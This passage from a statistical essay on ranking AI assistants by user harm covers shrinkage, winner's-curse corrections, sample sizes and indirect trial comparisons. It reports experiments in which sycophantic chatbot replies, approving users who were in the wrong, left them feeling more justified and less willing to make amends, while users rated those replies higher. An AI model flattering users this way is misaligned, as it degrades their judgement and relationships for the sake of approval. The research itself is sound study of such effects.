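| Minimum wage, five-point scale | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | 0.119 | 0.044 | 0.113 |
| Second experiment, minimum wage, share persuaded | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.051 |

The five-point scale distinguishes models better because it also counts people who changed their minds without switching sides. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks between first and third on both issues, and Grok 4 between second and fourth. We can therefore be fairly confident that Claude was more persuasive than Grok in these experiments, but the places in between remain uncertain.

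In the second experiment's combined estimates, Claude leads Grok by 6.9 points. That lead is less uncertain than the standard errors of 3 to 5 points suggest, because most of the variation between groups that makes those errors so large is common to all the models and cancels out when we compare models within the same group.

### Shrinkage

Confidence sets for ranks leave the estimates as they are. Shrinkage instead pulls each estimate towards the common mean, and pulls noisier estimates further. If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and arm $j$'s estimate has standard error $s_j$, the best guess at arm $j$'s effect is

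$$\tilde\theta_j = \bar\theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_j^2}\,(\hat\theta_j - \bar\theta).$$

Analysts can estimate $\sigma^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the estimates. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior distribution from the data. In the example of ten equally safe assistants, nearly all the variation is noise, so shrinkage would typically pull the ten estimates close to 4%.

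For the four models on immigration, the estimates have a variance of about 0.00029, of which about 0.00012 is noise, excluding the error from the shared placebo group. The fraction in the formula is therefore about 0.6. Claude's effect falls from 22.4 to 21.5 points, Grok's rises from 18.8 to 19.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 3.6 to 2.1. These figures are rough because four models are too few to estimate $\sigma^2$ well.

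Shrinkage can change the order of a ranking only when some estimates are more precise than others. In *Reply* (2022), Gu and Koenker rank 100 American counties by their effect on children's later incomes. Bucks County and Macomb County have almost the same raw estimates, 0.348 and 0.347, but their standard errors are 0.176 and 0.109. Bucks is second in the raw ranking, but after shrinkage Macomb is a strong candidate for the top ten and Bucks is not. Similarly, an assistant with few users could top a raw safety ranking but fall after shrinkage.

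True effects may not follow a bell curve. Most assistants might be about equally safe, for example, while one or two are far worse. The formula would then pull the dangerous ones too close to the rest. With many arms, analysts can drop the assumption and use Tweedie's formula,

$$E[\theta \mid y] = y + s^2\,\frac{f'(y)}{f(y)},$$

where $y$ is an arm's estimate and $f$ the density of the estimates across all arms. The correction moves an estimate towards values where estimates are more common. A reliable estimate of $f$ takes dozens of arms or more, which few AI trials will have.

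Shrinkage doesn't fully remove the winner's curse. Andrews and colleagues simulated the selection of promising neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas, using shrinkage based on a bell curve. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value in 1% to just over 80% of cases, depending on the area.

### Correcting the winner's estimate

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's estimate without assuming anything about how the true effects are distributed. Given that Claude came first on immigration, its estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's, so its errors follow a bell curve with the lower part cut off. Let $x_1$ be the winner's estimate, $x_2$ the runner-up's, $s$ the winner's standard error and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the corrected estimate is the $\mu$ that solves

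$$\frac{1 - \Phi\big((x_1 - \mu)/s\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((x_2 - \mu)/s\big)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

For Claude, $x_1$ is 0.224, $x_2$ is Gemini's 0.209 and $s$ is 0.014. The correction lowers the effect only slightly, from 22.4 points to 22.0, but widens the interval from 19.8–25.1 to 17.2–25.1. Allowing for the shared placebo group makes the correction smaller. The corrected interval can become extremely wide when the top two are nearly tied, so Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid version by default. The hybrid limits the width but guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners.

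Later methods apply to more than the top-ranked arm. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also gives informative intervals for arms that nearly won, and *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (2024) covers the selection of several arms at once, such as all those with statistically significant effects.

A simpler option is to choose the winner with half the data and estimate its effect with the other half. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, the site chosen this way had a true effect $514 lower on average than the site chosen with all the data, a loss of more than a quarter.

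JOBSTART also shows that a programme that clearly ranks first in a trial can do much worse elsewhere. The San Jose programme raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, far more than the programme at any other site. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy it at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135, with a standard error of about $1,315. The winner's curse probably doesn't explain the difference, because San Jose was so far ahead that correcting for it changed the estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the true effect probably differed between San Jose and the new sites, perhaps because the San Jose centre had close ties with local employers. They had to reconstruct the original standard errors, but their conclusion holds unless the reconstructed values are much too small.

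### Grades instead of ranks

A table with 50 ranks makes distinctions the data can't support, while 50 overlapping confidence sets are hard to read. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, propose grades as a compromise. They had sent each of a large group of American companies up to 1,000 fictitious job applications, with names that suggested a Black or a white applicant, and they wanted to grade 97 of the companies by how much they favoured white applicants.

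Their method treats each pair of companies as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, ranking it wrongly costs 1, and declaring a tie earns nothing. If $\pi$ is the probability, given the data, that company $i$ discriminates more than company $j$, then ranking $i$ as worse earns $\lambda\pi - (1 - \pi)$ on average. This is positive only when

$$\pi > \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}.$$

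Kline and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25, so a mistake counts four times as much as a correct ranking, and a single pair of companies gets different grades only if the order is at least 80% certain. With many companies, they choose the set of grades with the best total score, because deciding each pair separately could produce contradictions.

The method produced three grades, or four when it also took account of each company's industry. With four grades, the expected share of pairs in the wrong order was 5.2%. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black ones, while the eleven with the best grade showed very little bias. Industry helped because companies in the same industry tend to behave alike. For AI assistants, knowing the developer could help in the same way if models from one company have similar effects.

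We can apply the 80% rule to the four models on immigration, using the shrunken estimates. The probability that Claude is more persuasive than Gemini is about 77%, that Gemini is more persuasive than GPT-4.1 about 83%, and that GPT-4.1 is more persuasive than Grok about 54%. Claude and Gemini would therefore share one grade, and GPT-4.1 and Grok another. The confidence sets require much stronger evidence, so they couldn't separate any of these models.

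### How cautious a ranking should be

Economists disagree about how much evidence a ranking needs. Gu and Koenker limit the expected share of mistakes among the arms they select, while Mogstad and colleagues limit the probability of making any mistake. In *Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"* (2022), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues defend the stricter standard with the example of schools that dismiss low-ranked teachers. Their standard lets a school say that it has very probably dismissed nobody wrongly, whereas Gu and Koenker's lets it say only that few of its dismissals are wrong on average, which does little to reassure a teacher who may have been dismissed wrongly.

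They also compared the two methods on 100 American commuting zones (areas within which people live and work), using precise estimates of children's upward mobility. At a 5% error limit, their own method selected five zones for the top ten, and Gu and Koenker's selected eleven. Gu and Koenker replied with much noisier estimates for 100 counties. The strict method's confidence set for every county covered all ranks from 1 to 100, while Gu and Koenker's method selected two counties at a 5% limit and four at 30%. They accept that the strict standard may suit high-stakes decisions such as evaluating teachers, but point out that it finds fewer of the true leaders.

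For AI assistants, how strong the evidence must be depends on the decision. A regulator needs strong evidence that a product is worse before banning it, but a parent who has to pick one of four chatbots today doesn't. Gu and Koenker cite a 1950 result that, when estimates are equally precise and there is no other information, the best choice is the option with the highest average, even if no test can distinguish it from the others. Waiting for a statistically significant difference makes sense only if the parent can keep a safe default in the meantime.

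Gu and Koenker's other objection to league tables is that most things people rank have several qualities, so one may be better than another in some respects and worse in others. No statistical correction can fix this, because even with perfectly precise estimates, someone would still have to decide how many needless hospital visits are as bad as one missed emergency.

### How many people a trial of rare harms needs

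Persuasion is easy to measure because about one person in five changes sides. Serious harm is much rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in harm rates with an ordinary 5% test, a trial needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

people per assistant, where $p$ is the average harm rate.

| Harm rates with the two assistants | Difference | People per assistant |
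|---|---|---|
| 1.5% and 2.5% | 1 point | 3,100 |
| 1.75% and 2.25% | 0.5 points | 12,300 |
| 1.9% and 2.1% | 0.2 points | 77,000 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 235,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The first persuasion experiment had about 2,000 people per model. An experiment of that size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in a harm that affects 2% of users. As the last row shows, a trial would need almost half a million people to detect that one assistant doubles the rate of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users. Only a company with very many users could run such a trial.

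These figures are for one planned comparison. With four assistants and a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs, a study needs about 1.5 times as many people per assistant. With ten assistants and 45 pairs, it needs about 2.1 times as many, or roughly 6,600 per assistant to detect a one-point difference.

Finding out whether the difference between two assistants varies between users usually takes even more people. Suppose half the users are under 25. The estimated difference within each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, because it uses half the people. Subtracting one half's estimate from the other's doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction (a difference between two groups' effects) as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

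Large effects in opposite directions are an exception. In the invented table from the first section, assistant B raises harm by 1 point among ordinary users and lowers it by 6 points among vulnerable ones, who make up 20% of the population. The average difference is 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people per assistant. Detecting that the two groups' effects differ would take about 1,100, and showing that A is safer for ordinary users would take about 2,900. A trial far too small to find the best assistant overall could therefore show that different users need different assistants, provided the researchers knew which trait to look at.

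### What matching users to assistants could gain

Let $\mu_k(x)$ be the expected harm with assistant $k$ for people with traits $x$. The gain from giving each person the safest assistant for someone like them, compared with giving everyone the best single assistant, is

$$G = \min_k E[\mu_k(X)] - E\big[\min_k \mu_k(X)\big].$$

In the invented example, 2.4% of people would be harmed if everyone used the best single assistant, and 1.6% would be harmed if each person used the assistant safest for them, so $G$ is 0.8 percentage points. $G$ is zero if one assistant is safest for everyone, and it can never be negative.

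For that reason, an analyst can't simply put a forest's estimates into the formula. If ten assistants are equally safe for everyone, and the forest's estimates for each person have independent errors that are typically one point, the assistant that looks best for each person will seem about 1.5 points safer than it is, on average. The winner's curse then applies to every user separately, as it does to every child in Johansen's estimate for the Copenhagen nurses.

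The solution is to evaluate the matching on people whose data had no part in designing it. The analyst divides the trial's participants into two parts and uses one part to fit the forest, which gives a rule $\hat\pi(x)$ that assigns an assistant to each type of person. The same part determines the best single assistant, $\hat k$. For the $m$ people in the other part, the analyst calculates doubly robust scores $\hat\Gamma_{i,k}$, the per-person quantities whose average estimates each assistant's harm rate. The estimated gain is

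$$\hat G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\hat\Gamma_{i,\hat k} - \hat\Gamma_{i,\hat\pi(X_i)}\Big).$$

People contribute zero if the rule assigns them the best single assistant, $\hat k$. The standard error is the standard deviation of the terms divided by $\sqrt m$. Unlike $G$, the estimate can be negative, which would suggest that the rule does worse than giving everyone $\hat k$. The analyst can then swap the two parts and average the results, so that everyone's data are used in the evaluation.

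Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to A or B in equal numbers, the rule correctly gives B to vulnerable users and A to the others, and 5,000 people remain for the evaluation. The estimate of the true 0.8-point gain then has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. With four equally likely assistants, the margin would be about 0.9 points, and the analyst couldn't be sure that matching helped at all.

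The forest can match users to the right assistant even when its effect estimates are inaccurate. If B prevents harm to 6 in 100 vulnerable users and the forest estimates 2 in 100, it still assigns them B. Kamran, Makar and Wiens (2024), in *Learning to Rank for Optimal Treatment Allocation Under Resource Constraints*, prove that when people are ranked by how much they would benefit from one treatment, biased estimates can still produce the ideal order, and more accurate estimates don't always produce a better one. In simulations with little data, trees they built to optimise the order itself outperformed trees built for accuracy. Such a ranking would suit a clinic that can offer a supervised assistant to only some of its patients, but the clinic would still need a separate comparison to decide which assistant to offer.

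### What forests have found so far

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, fitted causal forests to two experiments with an AI writing partner, one on science funding (1,007 participants) and one on satellite security (894 participants). The AI helped people write a story about their own lives during a future event, such as a cyberattack on satellites. Control participants either read an expert's story on the same topic or used the AI to write about something unrelated.

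The personal stories made the risks feel much closer to participants' own lives than unrelated writing did, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. An exploratory analysis using the forests then tested whether the effect varied with traits such as age, income, distress and familiarity with the topic. Only familiarity remained significant after correction for the number of traits tested, and only in the comparison with unrelated writing. People less familiar with the topic were more affected in both experiments. Older people seemed less affected in both, but this could be due to chance. No trait reliably predicted who would change their opinion on policy.

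The effect varied in size but probably not in direction. In the science experiment, the stories made the risk feel closer by 1.09 standard deviations among people with low familiarity and by 0.52 among the rest. A regulator who wanted to limit this kind of influence would therefore rank the story arm worse for both groups. The experiments tested only one AI system, so they can't show whether different assistants suit different people.

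The persuasion experiments compared several models, and in the second one we can divide people by their original opinion. Among those who opposed a policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-5, by 26.2 points to 20.9. Among those who supported it, the two were about equally persuasive, at 11.8 and 11.9. GPT-5 was ahead only among supporters of lower college fees for illegal immigrants, by 2 points. With a few hundred people per model in that group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Grok was the least persuasive model in every group, so if persuasion is the harm, Grok was the safest model for all of them.

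Medical trials allow a stricter test because several large trials may study much the same treatment, so researchers can check whether a pattern found in one appears in another. But even large trials may show no variation in the treatment's effect that can guide its use, as Yadlowsky and colleagues found with the blood-pressure trials SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. This doesn't prove that the treatment works equally well for everyone, because variation is much harder to detect than an average effect.

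## Trials of single assistants and of people working with AI

Few experiments assign people to rival models. Most trials compare one AI assistant with a waiting list, or compare versions of it that differ in a single feature. Such a trial can show that an assistant helps or harms its users, but ranking it against others requires combining results from separate trials.

### One chatbot in nine versions

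*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial of 981 people that MIT and OpenAI ran jointly. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way to communicate with a chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

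None of the assigned versions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, but the trial could have missed small effects. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two of these groups, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores.

The trial became better known for finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Nobody randomised the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, the trial's co-author Cathy Mengying Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people. She points out that the trial didn't control how long people used the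 chatbot and had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Adjusting for time spent can also distort the randomised comparisons. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this adjustment when comparing chatbot versions in an earlier version of the same paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Suppose the engaging voice makes almost everyone talk for half an hour a day, while only very lonely people talk that long to the neutral voice. Comparing people who talked for the same time would then mean comparing ordinary users of the engaging voice with very lonely users of the neutral one, which would make the engaging voice look better than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to each voice, whatever their usage time, avoids this problem.

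In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but a trial of this size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

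### Therapy chatbots against a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a chatbot, to provide therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot, with daily prompts to use it, or to a waiting list.

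Symptoms improved significantly in all three groups of patients. Among people at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and body image fell by an average of 19%, significantly more than among those on the waiting list, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The researchers call the improvements comparable to those from ordinary outpatient therapy, but this comparison relies on other studies with other patients, because the trial assigned nobody to outpatient therapy. The researchers say that AI therapy still critically needs oversight by clinicians.

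A waiting list is a weak comparison because daily attention from any friendly app might help a little, and people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for help elsewhere. The trial therefore shows that Therabot with daily prompts is better than waiting, but not that it is better than a different chatbot.

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) ran a much larger trial in Mexico, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. They used Facebook and Instagram to recruit 1,964 women with mild to severe distress, and gave a random half of them free access to an app called Mindsurf. The app combines a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The other half waited six months for access.

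Over the six months, access improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. About 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. The benefits lasted even though use of the app fell quickly, from 82% of the women with access in the first week to 10% in week 26. Average use over the six months was about four hours.

The trial also tested the effect of extra use by randomly choosing, after three months, which women would keep full access for another three. The extension increased use by 39% but brought no further improvement. Because the extension was randomly assigned, this is better evidence on extra use than the MIT and OpenAI comparison of heavy and light users. But the trial studied a therapy app that most women had already stopped using, so it doesn't show that heavy use of a general chatbot is harmless.

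Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common among women with access to the app, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. Angelucci and colleagues found no evidence that the app made anyone's mental health worse, but these are net figures. If the app prevented severe depression in 4% of women and caused it in 1.3%, the difference would also be 2.7 points. Each woman was observed either with access or without it, so comparing the two groups can't rule this out. The trial's depression questionnaire leaves out the standard question about thoughts of self-harm, and 18% of the women didn't complete the six-month survey.

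### Changing one feature

Some experiments vary a single feature of an assistant to measure its effect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them too much. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most human judges had thought them in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

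| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but still clear. The tone of the reply and the label made no significant difference to either rating. Giving a sycophantic assistant a more neutral tone would therefore probably not make it safer in this respect.

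People preferred the sycophantic version, although it gave them worse advice. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. Ranking by user satisfaction would therefore put the sycophantic assistant first, even though its effect on people's relationships was worse.

The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much either version changed people's views compared with using no AI. The disapproving chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without it, which would account for part of the gap.

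We could predict a ranking of products from the effect of sycophancy and how sycophantic each product is. The prediction would be a reason to run a trial of the products, but it couldn't replace one. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models, which on average approved of the user's behaviour in 51% of cases where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Suppose, with invented rates, that the two versions in the live chat approved in 80% and 10% of conversations. If one product approves 14 percentage points more often than another, we would expect its users to feel more in the right by 1.04 × 14/70, or about 0.2 points. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the rate of approval and that the products don't differ in any other way that matters.

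### Chaining trials together

Suppose one trial compares assistant A with no AI, and another compares assistant B with no AI. Subtracting one effect from the other gives an estimate of how B compares with A, although nobody has tested them together. Statisticians call this an indirect comparison:

$$\hat\tau_{B,A} = \hat\tau_{B,0} - \hat\tau_{A,0}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2},$$

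where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard errors in the two trials. A network meta-analysis extends this to many treatments and trials, and can produce a full ranking.

Comparing A and B indirectly, through two trials that each test one assistant against no AI, takes about four times as many people as an equally precise trial that assigns people to A or B. Half the participants in each of the two trials are in the group without AI, and the errors of the two trials add up.

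The method also assumes that the trials' control groups get the same thing, that the trials measure the same outcome over a similar period, and that their participants are alike in any trait that changes the effect. Random assignment within each trial does not guarantee any of this, because nobody randomly assigned people to the trials.

An indirect comparison can mislead when the trials recruit different kinds of users. In the example from the first section, assistant A harms 1% of ordinary users and 10% of vulnerable ones, while assistant B harms 2% and 4%. Suppose that without AI, 1.5% of ordinary people and 8% of vulnerable people would come to harm. In a trial among ordinary users, A reduces harm by 0.5 percentage points. In a trial among vulnerable users, B reduces it by 4 points. The indirect comparison therefore favours B by 3.5 points. But an ordinary user who followed this ranking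 would choose B and face a 2% risk of harm, compared with 1% with A and 1.5% without AI.

Angelucci and colleagues informally compare Therabot and Mindsurf in this way. They put Therabot's effect on depression at 1.5 points on a standard questionnaire, about the same as the 1.5 to 1.6 points they found for Mindsurf. With 210 people in the Therabot trial and 1,964 in the Mindsurf trial, the difference between the two effects has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations, about as large as Mindsurf's whole effect. Therabot's participants had clinical diagnoses or a high risk of an eating disorder, while Mindsurf's were Mexican women who had reported distress on a short questionnaire. The trials also used slightly different versions of the depression questionnaire. The two chatbots could therefore be equally good, or either could be clearly better.

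Control groups vary widely in research on mental health chatbots. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises a review of 18 trials whose control groups included waiting lists, books, usual care, no treatment and virtual-reality therapy. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.56). In two trials that compared a chatbot with another conversational program, the estimate favoured the other program by 0.17 standard deviations, but the interval was so wide that either could have been much better. A chatbot tested against a waiting list will therefore tend to look better than an equally good one tested against another conversational program.

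Results also vary widely between trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found an average reduction in depression of 0.46 standard deviations. But it estimated that the true effect in a new, comparable setting could range from a reduction of 1.50 to an increase of 0.58. If results depend this much on the setting, a difference in results between two chatbots tested in different settings is weak evidence that one chatbot is better than the other.

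Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, combined 38 trials with 7,401 people to estimate the effect of chatbots on depression compared with any control condition. Tanely, Cing and colleagues used a network meta-analysis to rank AI chatbots, other digital programmes and control conditions. These larger reviews can help a health service decide whether to offer a chatbot at all, but not which one to choose, because they compare whole classes of treatment.

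Most products have no trial to chain with others. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of mental health chatbots based on language models had been rigorously tested to see whether they work. In another review it cites, only 18% of studies with clients had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and most of the studies measured users' experience rather than clinical outcomes. A ranking based on those studies would mostly show which chatbots people like, and a regulator could learn little from it about which ones are dangerous.

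### Carrying an estimate to another sample

Researchers can partly correct for differences between two groups of participants by reweighting. Chen and colleagues did this in the first of their persuasion experiments, to find out whether chatbots persuade more people than campaign advertisements do. For immigration, they tested both in the same experiment, and the effect was 20.3 percentage points for chatbots and 13.5 for advertisements. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they used an estimate from an earlier study.

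In that earlier study, an advertisement against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points. Its participants came from the same online platform and took a nearly identical survey, but they differed slightly from the new participants in the ten traits that both studies had recorded. Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones. In its simplest form, the reweighted effect is

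$$\hat\tau_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i W_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i W_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i (1 - W_i) Y_i}{\sum_i w_i (1 - W_i)},$$

where $W_i$ is 1 for people who saw the advertisement and 0 for the others. The weight $w_i$ shows how much more common people like $i$ are in the new sample than in the old one. If people over 60 make up 10% of the old sample and 20% of the new one, each of them gets a weight of 2.

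Reweighting lowered the advertisement's effect from 0.097 to 0.059. The chatbots' average effect was 0.136, so their lead over the advertisement doubled from about 4 percentage points to 8. The 3.8-point correction is almost as large as the 4.2-point gap between the most and least persuasive of the four models on this issue. If separate studies had tested those models, differences between the participants could have changed their ranking.

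The reweighted figure may be unreliable. The two samples were similar in every recorded trait, so a drop of 40% is possible only if the advertisement's effect varies steeply with some of those traits. Reweighting also normally makes an estimate less precise, because the estimate then depends more on fewer people, but here the standard error fell from 0.016 to 0.008. Finally, reweighting can't correct for traits that the studies didn't record or for changes in public debate between studies.

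### People, AI or both

A ranking can also include ways of combining people with AI. For medical diagnosis, the arms might be a doctor alone, an AI model alone, and a doctor who sees the model's advice. The methods for comparing several assistants apply to these arms without change.

We can't predict how well a person and a model will perform together from how well each performs alone. In Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice, the models identified conditions well on their own, but people using them did no better than people without AI.

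Some trials compare AI with human help directly. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial that assigned distressed university students to 12 weeks of conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. At 12 weeks, the students using the AI had less anxiety than those in group therapy. Both treatments were tested in the same trial, so this comparison doesn't require separate studies to be similar. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the investigators still think AI is probably best used early on or alongside other care. No group received both AI and therapy, so the trial couldn't test this combination.

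The ranking can depend on which outcome is measured. Metko describes a two-week trial in which new students at a Canadian university exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot or a human peer, or wrote a journal. Only the students with a human peer became less lonely. They had met their peer in person at the start, which may explain some of the benefit.

AI alone is often the hardest arm to include, because few hospitals or courts would let a model make serious decisions by itself. Researchers can calculate what a model would have recommended in past cases, but they can't always tell what would have happened if someone had followed the recommendation. For example, if a judge jailed a defendant whom the model would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

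Participants can also combine AI with human help on their own initiative. In the Mexican trial, access to Mindsurf made women 35% more likely to see a therapist. Angelucci and colleagues found that the extra therapy didn't explain most of the app's benefit. A health service would want to know the total effect of offering the app, including the effect of that therapy, but a trial of the same app where therapists are unavailable might find a different effect.

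### A chatbot for hospital patients

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested patients, a chatbot and doctors together in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. A randomly chosen half of certain doctors' patients could describe their symptoms to the chatbot and ask it for advice before the appointment.

The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, because a harmful medicine could lead to a lawsuit, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

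Doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the effects of offering it are much smaller than the estimated effects on those who used it.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Effect on those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Diagnostic testing | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

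The last column is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the share of patients who used the chatbot. For prescriptions, this is 4.6/0.17, or about 27. Chen, Li and colleagues describe the effects on users as roughly five times the intention-to-treat effects, but dividing by 0.17 makes them nearly six times as large. The division is valid only if the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. It also estimates the effect only for patients who take up such an offer, who in this hospital were more often young, male and employed.

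In the Mexican trial, by contrast, 87% of the women with access downloaded the app, so the effect of offering it was almost equal to the effect on its users. Two assistants with different uptake could therefore rank in one order by the effect of offering them and in the opposite order by the effect on their users.

It is unclear whether the hospital chatbot made patients safer. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed. The fall in return visits was only marginally significant and may mean patients sought care elsewhere. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

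The effects were also concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority. A trial of the same chatbot in a hospital with more doctors of the second kind might have found almost no effect.

The experiment also tested whether the chatbot affected patients who didn't have it. A doctor who sees many patients with printed-out AI advice might start to prescribe less to everyone. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups and offered the chatbot only to patients of doctors in one group. Patients without access fared the same in both groups, so there was no sign of a spillover. But in the exposed group, only about 17% of half the patients, or one in twelve, brought the chatbot's advice to a doctor. Doctors might change their habits if most of their patients did so.

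### When a judge sees advice in only some cases

Spillovers seem more likely when the professional uses the AI. In one trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a computer-generated risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that comparing the even and odd cases may not isolate the score's effect, because the same judge decides all of them and may treat each one differently depending on what happened in the others.

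They model how willing a judge is to follow the advice when it conflicts with the judge's own view. In one model, the judge follows it only after seeing it often enough. If $Z_m$ is 1 when case $m$ came with advice and 0 when it didn't, the probability of following the advice in the next case is

$$J_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} Z_m > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

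where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 60%. In a trial that provides advice in half the cases, the judge keeps to an established routine and ignores the advice, so the trial finds no effect. If the court then provides it in every case, the judge starts following it, and it changes many decisions.

A trial can also overstate the effect. In another of Raji and Liu's models, a judge can respond to only a limited number of high-risk warnings. Suppose the judge can act on ten a week, and a trial with advice in half the cases produces ten a week. The judge acts on all of them. When the court provides advice in every case, there are 20 warnings a week and the judge acts on only half. In a third model, the judge loses trust after seeing the advice turn out wrong, so a mistake in one case reduces the influence of good advice in later ones.

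All three models describe how the judge treats other cases that come with advice. The judge might also apply patterns learned from the risk scores to cases without a score. Decisions in the two sets of cases would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the effect.

How much this problem matters in real courts is still unknown. Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the Wisconsin trial and found that different trial designs would lead to different estimates, but they didn't observe judges who received advice in different shares of their cases.

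### Randomising cases or professionals

Let $Y(z, s)$ be the outcome of a case when its professional receives AI advice in a share $s$ of all cases, with $z = 1$ if this particular case comes with advice and $z = 0$ if it doesn't. A trial that randomises cases, and provides advice in half of them, estimates

$$E[Y(1, 0.5) - Y(0, 0.5)].$$

A trial that randomises professionals, so that some always have the advice and others never do, estimates

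$$E[Y(1, 1) - Y(0, 0)].$$

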